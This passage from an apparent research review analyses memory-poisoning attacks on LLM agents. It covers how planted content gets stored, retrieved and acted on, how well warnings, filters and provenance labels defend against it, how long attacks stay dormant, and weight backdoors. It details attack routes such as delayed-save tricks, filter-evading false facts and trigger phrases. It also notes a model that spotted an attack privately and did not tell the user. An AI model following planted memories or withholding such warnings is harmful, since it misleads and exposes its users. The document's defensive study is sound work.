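The product around the model also affects how often planted content is stored. GPT-5.5 stored almost all of it when the researchers used instructions and document formats modelled on ChatGPT's, and less when they used formats modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. The researchers reconstructed these instructions and formats partly from leaked system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give their models, so the test only approximates the real products.

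### From storage to action

For the later steps, the researchers started new sessions for 400 of the goals, without the original document. Half of the sessions were chats of three to six turns, and half were tasks in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw. In each half, the user's requests were related to the planted memory in 100 sessions and unrelated in the other 100.

The researchers put the memories in the store themselves. To get realistic wording, they asked each model directly to save the goal, and used another model's version if that model refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 56.5% of the action goals even when asked this way, so its results for the later steps include memories that it would probably never have written.

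The system for selecting memories returned the planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A more common kind of search, which ranks memories by similarity to the request, returned it about as often for related requests, but for action goals it also returned it for at least 98% of unrelated requests. This kind of search always returns a fixed number of memories, however weak the match.

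When the planted memory was in context and the request was related to it, the models followed the memory in 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek) of chats and in 60% (Claude) to 89% (Gemini) of agent tasks. The abstract also gives the 60–89% range. Pulipaka and colleagues describe it as a share of successful retrievals in the full paper, but as a share of successful injections in the conference version of the abstract. The two shares are close here because related requests nearly always triggered retrieval. Leaving out unrelated requests raises the figures more, since the agents followed the planted memory in 45.5% of all 1,200 agent tasks.

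Data-theft goals were among the hardest to plant, but models were most likely to act on them once they were in memory. Claude stored such a goal in one of 675 tests across all attacks and defences in the tool design. When the researchers put these goals in its memory, it acted on them in 44% of tasks, more than for any other kind of action goal. The other five models also acted most often on data-theft goals. A model may therefore reject an instruction in a document but follow the same instruction when it comes from its own memory.

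### The end-to-end calculation

Consider GPT-5.5 with a memory manager, an action goal and a related later request. The manager stored the memory in 46.5% of tests, the later search returned it in 96%, and the agent acted on it in 79%:

0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.35

By this estimate, about 35% of attempts would succeed. This assumes that passing one step doesn't change a memory's chance of passing the next.

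The paper's own end-to-end figure for GPT-5.5 is 65.0%, mainly because it starts from a higher storage rate, 79%. The paper labels the figure "external memory-manager", but this refers to how the system selected memories for the later session, not how it stored them. The 79% is much closer to the rate for GPT-5.5 saving its own memories than to the manager's 46.5%. The fairer comparison with the paper's 65.0% is 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 69%.

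The paper gives end-to-end figures for five of the six models, leaving out DeepSeek. For related requests they are as follows:

| Model | Preferences and beliefs: stored | Preferences and beliefs: end to end | Actions: stored | Actions: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 41.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 58.0% | 79.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
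| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 73.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 69.0% | 83.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini stored false preferences at almost the same rate, but the attack succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. The 3.0% for Claude comes from three memories out of 100, all of which the agent later retrieved and acted on. For unrelated requests, no model's end-to-end rate exceeded 1% for preferences or 5% for actions.

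These figures also allow a rough test of the assumption that the steps are independent. In eight of the ten cases, multiplying the storage rate in this table by the separately measured retrieval and action rates gives a lower result than the paper's end-to-end figure, by at most about eight percentage points. With 100 tests per figure, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but together they suggest that memories that pass one step are slightly more likely to pass the next, perhaps because the most relevant memories are the easiest both to find and to use. The 35% estimate may therefore be a little low.

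The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the figures aren't overall success rates for the real products. Claude's figure is far above its rates in the main tests, which shows how much the selection matters. The check does show that results from the simulated products carried over to the real ones.

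### Two agents running the same model

Dash and colleagues (June 2026) built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, an agent handles a web page, email, file or similar item that contains planted text. The researchers inspect the agent's memory after that session, then ask a related question in a new session. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

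Their "attack success rate" is a storage rate in this report's terms. Their second measure is the share of stored cases in which the agent's later response reflects the planted text, so it combines retrieval and action. The attacks covered all four kinds of memory write that the researchers distinguish, from explicit instructions to reusable procedures.

| Route and type of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later used |
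|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to save immediately | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction to save after the user's next reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Condensed history | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Standing policy: plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Standing policy: false record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
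| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row gives an end-to-end rate. This doesn't require the rates to be independent, because the second is measured only on memories that the agent stored. The end-to-end rates average about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The first two rows again show that storage rates can be misleading, since OpenClaw stored the delayed instruction almost four times as often as the immediate one, but the end-to-end rates were 9% and 8%.

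Both agents used the same model, so the gap between them must come from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its history sooner, and loads its saved memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw loads a memory only when the agent decides to search for it. The experiment doesn't separate these differences, so it can't show how much each contributes.

The results for one model may not hold for others. For some sources, such as email and web pages, the researchers also gave the agent the text directly, with a label and an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An agent that reads an ordinary web page may get no such warning, so the storage rates could be higher in practice.

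### AgentPoison, MINJA and a more realistic re-test

Two older attacks had high success rates, but both sets of experiments made the attacker's task easier than it would be against a typical personal assistant. *AgentPoison* (Chen et al., 2024) reported an average success rate of at least 80% against three agents: one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that worked with health records. Planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the store. The researchers put these entries directly into the store, so the experiments tested whether the agents would retrieve and act on them, but not whether the agents would store them.

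*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that does not assume direct access to the agent's memory. An ordinary user plants records through normal queries, and those records then affect other users of the same agent. The paper reported a success rate above 95% for planting records and above 70% for the full attack on most datasets.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-tested MINJA on a health-records agent. The attack tried to make the agent return one patient's data in place of another's. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. After the researchers added six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini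 and zero on Llama.

The re-test's "injection success rate" for GPT-4o-mini also fell, from 100% to 27%. The researchers attribute this to genuine entries displacing planted ones in the search results, so the rate partly measures retrieval. When they let the agent retrieve ten entries per query instead of three, attack success rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

This result is less reassuring for other agents. The health-records agent compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. That method favours genuine entries worded almost the same as the question. Pulipaka and colleagues searched 40 to 60 memories by meaning instead, and the search still returned the planted one in at least 90% of related cases. They also found that existing memories usually made little difference to whether a model stored a false one.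 Genuine memories may protect an agent by competing with planted ones in a search, but they don't seem to stop the agent from storing planted ones.

### Warnings and labels

*The Price of Safety* (2026) divides defences into those that act when the agent writes a memory, when it reads one, and just before a memory affects a decision. Write-time defences have the advantage of stopping the attack before the planted content is stored.

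The cheapest write-time defence is an instruction to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions in the design where the assistant saves its own memories:

- a fixed warning in the system prompt not to save things merely because a document says so;
- a tuned warning, which an automatic method had improved using examples of attacks and of legitimate requests;
- marking, which puts labels around the document to show that it is untrusted and adds a reminder after it;
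- the fixed warning and marking together.

They tested each defence against the original attack and an adaptive version, which they had adjusted with knowledge of the defences. The table gives the share of tests in which the model stored the false memory, first for the original attack and then for the adaptive one.

| Goal and model | No defence (original attack only) | Fixed warning | Tuned warning | Marking | Fixed warning and marking |
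|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferences and beliefs** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
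| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |
| **Actions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 83.5 / 56.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 70.0 / 59.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 82.5 / 69.5 | 2.0 / 7.0 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 53.0 / 73.0 | 2.5 / 37.5 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 2.5 / 1.0 |
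| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 66.0 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 40.5 / 22.0 | 28.0 / 14.5 |

How well a defence works can depend heavily on the model. The fixed warning stopped every attack on Gemini but barely affected how often GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stored false preferences. Marking worked on Kimi, where the adaptive attack often got past the tuned warning. On DeepSeek, marking did little and the tuned warning worked better. An operator who changes models would therefore need to test the defence again. The table doesn't include results for the tuned warning and marking together, although each seems to help in some cases where the other is weak.

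The adaptive attack did worse than the original in several of the combinations tested. An attacker who focused on one model and one defence might do better, so the low figures may understate the worst case.

These defences can still greatly reduce the end-to-end success rate. With the tuned warning, GPT-5.5 stored 7.0% of action goals under the adaptive attack. If the later steps succeeded as often as before, about 5% of attempts would succeed (0.07 × 0.96 × 0.79), compared with about 69% for the original attack with no defence.

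The two warnings didn't seem to interfere with ordinary use. Given 70 direct requests to remember something, every model saved a memory at least 98.6% of the time, and the saved content matched the request in 95% of cases overall. But none of these requests involved a document. A strict warning seems most likely to get in the way when a user asks the assistant to save something from outside text, such as the renewal date in an uploaded contract.

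### Filters and plausible falsehoods

Another approach is to screen text before the agent can save it. Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect prompt injection:

| Filter | Detects attacks with explicit signs | Detects plausible-looking attacks | Flags harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
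| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

These filters look for signs of an instruction to the model, but a plausible false fact contains no instruction. The agent saves it because it looks worth saving. After the researchers retrained or adapted three of the filters on memory attacks, each still missed more than half of the plausible-looking ones. This gap matters less on OpenClaw than the table suggests, because OpenClaw stored only 8% of plausible false facts, compared with 64.5% for Hermes.

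*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found a more severe case of the same problem in Aegis, a memory system from the author's own company. In a standard test, its screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections. It caught none of 360 plainly worded false statements, such as one that gave a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored memories, but they cut the accuracy of the system's answers from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew what questions to expect and could write to the memory through an untrusted channel, so the experiment measures the screening, not whether an agent would save the statements itself.

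Karunanidhi argues that a better filter wouldn't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes a false statement about a user from a true one. The filter would already need the correct information to detect the error. This seems right for a filter that checks only the text, but a system could do better by comparing the statement with existing memories or checking who made it.

Checking entries one at a time can also miss attacks spread across several memories. *MemIncept* describes an attack in which several memories that each look harmless work together to steer an agent. Its abstract reports success rates comparable to those of more obvious attacks but gives no figures.

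### Confirmation by the user

Both Rehberger and Schneier et al. recommend asking the user before an assistant saves a memory. None of the studies here measures how well this works, but two attacks give evidence that a weak version can fail. In MPBench, the attack that OpenClaw stored most often waited for the user to give a common reply such as "yes". Rehberger's attack on Gemini used a similar reply. In both cases, the user seemed to agree to something without having seen the memory.

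Confirmation should work better if the program shows the exact entry and its source, and saves nothing until the user approves it. But the user still has to notice a planted entry, and many people would approve "prefers Brand X drinks" without much thought, especially if the assistant asks for approval several times a day.

Warning the user about suspicious content would also help. In the tests of false preferences by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% of the cases where it saved nothing. The other five models did so in fewer than 5%. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the attack in its private reasoning, then answered the user's question without mentioning it. It didn't save the false memory, but the user had no reason to stop trusting the document.

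### Checking where a memory came from

Tracking where a claim came from (its provenance) could help against plausible falsehoods, because the system can record that "the user prefers Brand X" came from a marketing page rather than the user without having to judge whether it is true. A strict system could refuse to save claims about the user from such sources, while a more permissive one could save them with a label and give them less weight later.

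Aegis takes the permissive approach. It labels each memory as trusted or untrusted according to how it arrived, then ranks memories in a search by a weighted sum:

score = a × similarity + b × trust

With the product's default weights, an untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its similarity score is more than 0.175 higher, which outweighs its lower trust. The planted statements gained 0.32 because their wording was close to the expected questions, so Karunanidhi found no statistically significant difference between this defence and no defence.

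A larger weight on trust raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% in a store where most untrusted memories were harmless. It did this by excluding untrusted content, so it failed when Karunanidhi tested a store where the correct answers had also come from untrusted sources. The search returned none of the relevant memories for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi found no weight that worked in both situations and proposes reserving a limited share of search results for untrusted memories, but hasn't built this.

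*Membrane* (2026) had more success with low weights. When it reduced the weight of unvetted entries to 0.1, planted entries stopped appearing in searches. However, it tested the memory of a safety filter, which can probably do without unvetted entries more easily than a personal assistant can do without emails and web pages.

The label also has to survive when the agent summarises a page in its own notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses the term "laundering" for cases where an untrusted origin is lost this way. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) responds by basing trust in a memory on the platform's own records instead of the memory's wording. This requires the platform to record the source when the agent first reads the page and to copy that record to everything the agent derives from the page.

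### Saving less

Dash and colleagues call narrow rules about what an agent may save the simplest first line of defence. Their comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes supports this, though the two agents differ in other ways. A test of five memory managers by Pulipaka and colleagues also supports it, since the cautious managers often saved nothing in doubtful cases. The test didn't measure how many useful memories these managers missed.

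Automating this caution can go badly wrong. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a language model help score how far the agent could trust each new memory, and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were malicious. Every accepted memory had the maximum trust score, so a later check using the same scores would not have removed any of them.

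### What newer models change

Later models resist prompt injection better than the six in *Hidden in Memory*. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists it better than Sonnet 4.6, and in a separate system card describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 models in August 2026.

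These results concern prompt injection in general, and a model that resists it well could still save false preferences. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the action goals but 64% of the false preferences and beliefs. Safety training may make a model more likely to reject an instruction to leak files without making it more likely to reject a planted note about soft drinks.

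Evidence about memory in newer models is thin and mixed. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes how a ChatGPT-generated image led Claude Opus 4.7 to save false memories for future chats, although recent Opus models are much harder to attack than earlier ones. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents running Opus 4.7 and three other models. They say it is difficult to get such agents to overwrite their memory files using outside content, but they base this on an initial exploration and give no success rate. Both findings could be right, because they involve different kinds of memory. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that agents treat their instruction files as more privileged, whereas a chat assistant's memory tool exists to save facts that come up in conversation.

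## How long planted content lasts and what activates it

An agent may act on a planted memory a day after saving it, months later, or never. This depends on the trigger and on whether the agent retrieves that entry over the others in its memory.

### Kinds of trigger

The Brand X preference takes effect when a related topic comes up. Pulipaka and colleagues found that such attacks rarely succeed when the later request is unrelated. The publisher can expect many readers to ask about drinks eventually but can't know when, and some never will. Defenders can't predict the moment either, because they would have to foresee every request that might bring up drinks.

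*MemHarmBench* tested the effect of relevance, but the result is hard to interpret. Agents ranked several options, and a planted rule told them to favour one. They favoured it 20 to 25 percentage points more often when it fitted the user's request well than when it fitted poorly. However, the fit also varied in the planting session, where agents stored the rule 25 to 30 points more often when the fit was good. More frequent storage could therefore explain the whole increase.

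Other planted instructions take effect after something the user is almost certain to do. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the trigger was a reply such as "yes", which came one turn later. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* uses harmless requests in a later interaction as triggers, and in one of its examples the planted instruction takes effect the next time the agent uses its email tool. Such instructions are likely to activate soon, but the user gets no warning because the request may have nothing to do with the page that carried the instruction.

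An entry can also be triggered by a specific phrase. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes entries that stay dormant in normal use and take effect when the phrase appears, with success rates of up to 95%. This gives the attacker the most control over timing, but the attacker has to get the phrase to the agent after planting the entry, which isn't necessary when the trigger is a topic. An attacker might type the phrase into a shared assistant or put it in a document that the user's agent will read. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the phrase, although someone who reads the memory store may see it there.

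How reliably a date works as a trigger depends on what keeps track of it. If the attacker has created a scheduled job, the computer's timer starts it on time. If the date is only part of a stored note, the model needs the note in its context on the right day and has to connect the note to the date. Ding and colleagues cite TriggerBench, a benchmark of whether agents act on a stored condition without a reminder, in which performance fell severely as the context grew. TriggerBench doesn't test attacks, but an agent would presumably overlook a planted condition just as easily.

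Some entries reach the model unconditionally because the program loads them into every session. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should forget, notes that many deployed systems put a user's full set of memories into each prompt. Xie and colleagues found that always-loaded entries reached the model every time, while entries that depended on a search did so about half the time. In 79% of the failures, the agent never ran a search.

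SpAIware's planted instruction took effect whenever it was loaded, because it applied to every message. An entry like the Brand X preference takes effect only when its topic comes up, even if the entry is always loaded.

### Following one planted text through many sessions

The fullest evidence on what happens after planting comes from MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. It consists of 155 trajectories, each a series of three to 60 separate task sessions that share one memory store. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed ones after a long history of ordinary conversation.

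In each run, the attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker does nothing after that. Before each later session, the memory system retrieves entries for the new request, and after the session it writes new ones. The researchers keep the retrieved entries out of the record the system uses to write new entries, so the attacker's text can't spread merely because the system copies its own memories.

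The attacker's goal depends on the domain. In banking, for example, it is a $10 transfer to a particular account, and in travel it is a recommendation for a particular hotel. The researchers check in each later session whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

The table gives results for unmodified attack text in the single-domain trajectories, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model.

| Memory system | What it stores | Stored | Retrieved, share of later sessions | Acted on, share of later sessions | Acted on when retrieved | Runs affected at least once |
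|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| Letta | A small core memory plus searchable archives | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past sessions | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 38.7% |

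The retrieval rate here covers all later sessions, including those in runs where the system stored nothing. Multiplying it by the rate at which the agent acts on retrieved content gives the share of later sessions affected. Multiplying by the storage rate as well would count storage twice.

Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, yet it affected only 8% to 21% of their later sessions. Much of the difference arises at retrieval. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts extracted from that record. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but the search results left it out. A scan of the store could therefore find text that the model never receives. Mem0, by contrast, often failed to store the text, but its storage and retrieval rates are so close that stored text must have come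 back in most later sessions.

Letta had fewer affected runs than Graphiti but about twice the share of affected sessions (last column), which suggests that when the text did work in Letta, it kept working. This comparison is rough because longer runs count for more in the session figures.

In 21% to 25% of runs, the agent also did what the attacker wanted in the session where it first read the text, so not all of these attacks were dormant. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* excludes such cases because its definition requires the planting session to pass without harm. MemoryDojo is therefore better evidence of how long planted text remains effective than of how long it can stay dormant.

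Attack text tuned to each memory system was more effective, affecting 30% to 71% of runs and 9% to 46% of later sessions. Tuning raised the share of later sessions affected by under two percentage points for Graphiti and about 31 for Letta.

The researchers also tried the tuned text on three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved it in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15%. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved it in 38% of later sessions and the agent acted on it in 0.3%. A high retrieval rate is therefore a poor guide to harm unless the model is also known.

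### Spread into new entries

Planted text may come back from the entry that the system wrote in the planting session, which Yang and colleagues call persistence, or from an entry it wrote later, which they call propagation. Suppose an agent retrieves a false preference for sending invoices to some address and follows it. The record of that session now includes an invoice sent to that address, and the memory system may turn this into a new entry.

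With the unmodified text, most retrievals involved only original entries:

| Memory system | Original entries only | Later entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Letta | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% |

Later entries were present in 18% to 40% of the sessions where planted text came back, and in 37% to 63% with the tuned text. Deleting only the original entry at that point would have left planted text in the agent's memory. The later entries are also harder to trace, because the system made them from the agent's own work and not directly from the hostile document.

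Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may make an instruction look like an established practice. Their evidence is that tuned text both spread more and led to more action. This is plausible, but the cause could also run the other way, since an agent that follows the instruction more often creates more records of doing so. Separating the two would require deleting the new entries and checking whether the agent becomes less likely to act.

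Planted content can also re-enter the context through links between memory entries. In one Memora run, the search returned a harmless fact but not the poisoned record of the session it came from. Memora then followed the link from that fact and added the full record to the context. A filter that checked only the direct search results would have missed the poisoned record.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a similar loop, in which a reused procedure can become part of the evidence from which an agent learns its next skill. *Zombie Agents* (2026) studied planted instructions that later memory updates renew, and found that cutting old text, summarising it and ranking it in searches did not reliably remove them. These are ordinary ways to keep a memory store manageable, and none is designed to check whether an entry is legitimate.

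### Changes of topic and later sessions

Yang and colleagues used the mixed trajectories to test whether planted text still works when the agent moves on to other kinds of tasks. They don't say whether these runs used the unmodified or the tuned text, but the results look more like those for the tuned text.

Agents acted on the planted text in 11% to 38% of later sessions within the attack's domain, but in only 0% to 6% of those outside it. Retrieval also fell outside the domain, but in most systems it fell less than the rate of action. Memora, for example, retrieved the text in 84% of sessions inside the domain and 71% of those outside it. Once the text was retrieved, the rate at which agents acted on it fell from 29% inside the domain to 5% outside. Topic therefore affects both whether the system retrieves the text and whether the model treats it as relevant.

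Agents using A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora acted on the planted text in a larger share of the first ten sessions after planting than of sessions more than 30 later. With Letta, that share stayed at about 15%, and the system kept retrieving the text in more than half of sessions. Letta supplies its core memory whatever the request, so text stored there doesn't have to match a search each time.

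The decline is believable but is based on few long runs. Only six of the 31 mixed trajectories continue for more than 30 sessions after planting, so the last group contains different tasks from the first, which could explain some of the decline. The result for Letta also comes from these six trajectories, each run with four attack goals, but it shows that planted text can remain active for at least 31 sessions without help from the attacker.

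### Planting in a memory that is already full

Most of these runs started with an empty memory store, which is unrealistic for someone who has used an assistant for a year. For the last set of trajectories, the researchers filled the memory with 38 to 62 sessions of ordinary conversation, about 50 on average, before planting anything. They then ran the mixed tasks as before, with 124 runs for each memory system.

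| Memory system | Retrieved, no history | Retrieved, with history | Acted on, no history | Acted on, with history | Runs affected, no history | Runs affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
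| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The attack weakened on every system, mainly because the systems retrieved the planted text less often. Storage of that text hardly changed. The drop in retrieval fits the earlier test on a health-records agent, in which a few genuine entries displaced planted ones in the search results.

In Memora's figures, the attack worked in 45% of runs but in only 5% of later sessions. The rates differ because a run can contain dozens of sessions and counts as affected if the attack succeeds in at least one. The 45% is more relevant for a harm that has to happen only once, such as a leaked password, while the 5% better indicates how often a user would receive biased shopping advice.

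Letta went from the highest share of affected sessions with empty stores to none with full ones, although it still stored the text in 96% of runs. A safety ranking of the memory systems would therefore have moved Letta from last to first. Yang and colleagues think that existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material, but the experiment doesn't test this.

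A separate test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers planted the tuned text halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the start, the share of affected later sessions fell from 46% to 7% for Letta and by smaller amounts for A-MEM, Memora and Graphiti, but rose from 21% to 25% for Mem0.

A new user's assistant may therefore be easier to influence than one with a long history. But the 50 sessions came before planting, so this test measures competition from older memories, not the effect of leaving an entry dormant for 50 sessions.

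### Shorter delays in other benchmarks

*MemHarmBench* varies the delay directly, over a much smaller range. After the rule was planted, the agent went through zero, two or four unrelated business sessions and then received the same final task. The agent was Claude Code, running either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the cases where the agent had stored the rule at the start, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

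The decline was uneven across cases. For each model, nine cases that had succeeded with no delay failed after four sessions, while three that had failed with no delay succeeded. Some of this is probably chance variation between runs, so a single failed trigger is weak evidence that an entry has stopped working.

Xie and colleagues tested only attacks that spanned two consecutive sessions. Even then, the full attack succeeded in only 42% of attempts. On average, agents stored the planted content in 77% of attempts, loaded it in 86% of stored cases and acted on it in 65% of loaded cases.

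That rate varied widely with the attacker's goal, from 74% for false facts to 36% for actions and only 7% for preferences. But Pulipaka and colleagues found end-to-end rates of 41% to 74% for preferences and beliefs when the later request was related. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues tried to bias choices for which the agent already had criteria. When a loaded entry had no effect, it was most often because the agent kept to those criteria. Similarly, a planted preference for Brand X might have little influence when a user asks for the cheapest drink, but more when the user asks for any suggestion.

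*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested "long-horizon" attacks on six models and found that memory poisoning succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. It succeeded in 39% of cases against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which resisted every attempt to inject a task through the material it was reading. The benchmark measures an attack's length by the number of turns the attacker takes, up to 12 for memory poisoning. This reflects the attacker's effort, not how long planted content stays dormant.

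### Test sessions and calendar time

Claims about deployed agents usually describe delays of days or weeks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, for example, describes a stored observation that steers an agent "days or weeks later", but this is an illustration of what could happen, not a measurement. The benchmarks above instead count sessions, which researchers can run one after another. *MemHarmBench* allows at most 15 minutes for each stage of its main study.

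The number of sessions doesn't determine how much time has passed. Thirty-one sessions take about three days for someone who starts ten a day, and about seven months for someone who starts one a week. MemoryDojo's longest delays could correspond to either length of time.

The number of sessions probably predicts retrieval better than the number of days. Time alone doesn't change a stored sentence, but each session can add entries that compete with it or copies that reinforce it. Over several months, however, a company may replace the model, change how its product searches memory, or delete old summaries, and a user may review the saved memories and remove some. The benchmarks don't include these changes, so a planted entry could last for less time in practice than its survival over 30 test sessions suggests. It could also last longer if the user seldom opens the assistant and never checks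 what it has saved. The number of days also matters to defenders, who need time to notice the entry and respond.

### Backdoors in a model's weights

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the model behaved normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that such models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. Their scanner gets a model to repeat those examples and reconstructs likely triggers from them. It needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent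 Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor about Harry Potter and reports that only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

These findings don't apply to planted memory, which leaves the weights unchanged. A model can pass the scan and load a poisoned entry an hour later, because the scan doesn't examine the memory store. The failure of safety training to remove a backdoor is also little evidence of how hard a planted memory is to remove, since deleting an entry requires no training. MemoryDojo's results don't apply to backdoors either. Planted text became less effective on most systems as other memories accumulated, but a backdoor doesn't need to be retrieved from memory, so adding ordinary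 conversations would not displace it. *SilentCall* (2026), for example, describes an agent whose weights contain a backdoor that leaks credentials when the system date is in 2026.

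## The detection window between planting and action

Dormancy hides the link between a planted entry and the harm it does, but it also gives the defender time. The detection window is the time, or the number of sessions, between planting and the first harmful action. Suppose the window lasts W, the defender takes D to detect the planted content, and removing it takes R. Disruption succeeds if

D + R < W

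In the Brand X example, W is two weeks, so a user who spots the false preference after ten days and deletes it at once is in time. A user who reviews saved memories every 30 days may miss the window. If the review is equally likely to fall on any day of the cycle, the chance that it falls within the window is 14/30, or about 47%, and the user still has to recognise the entry as false.

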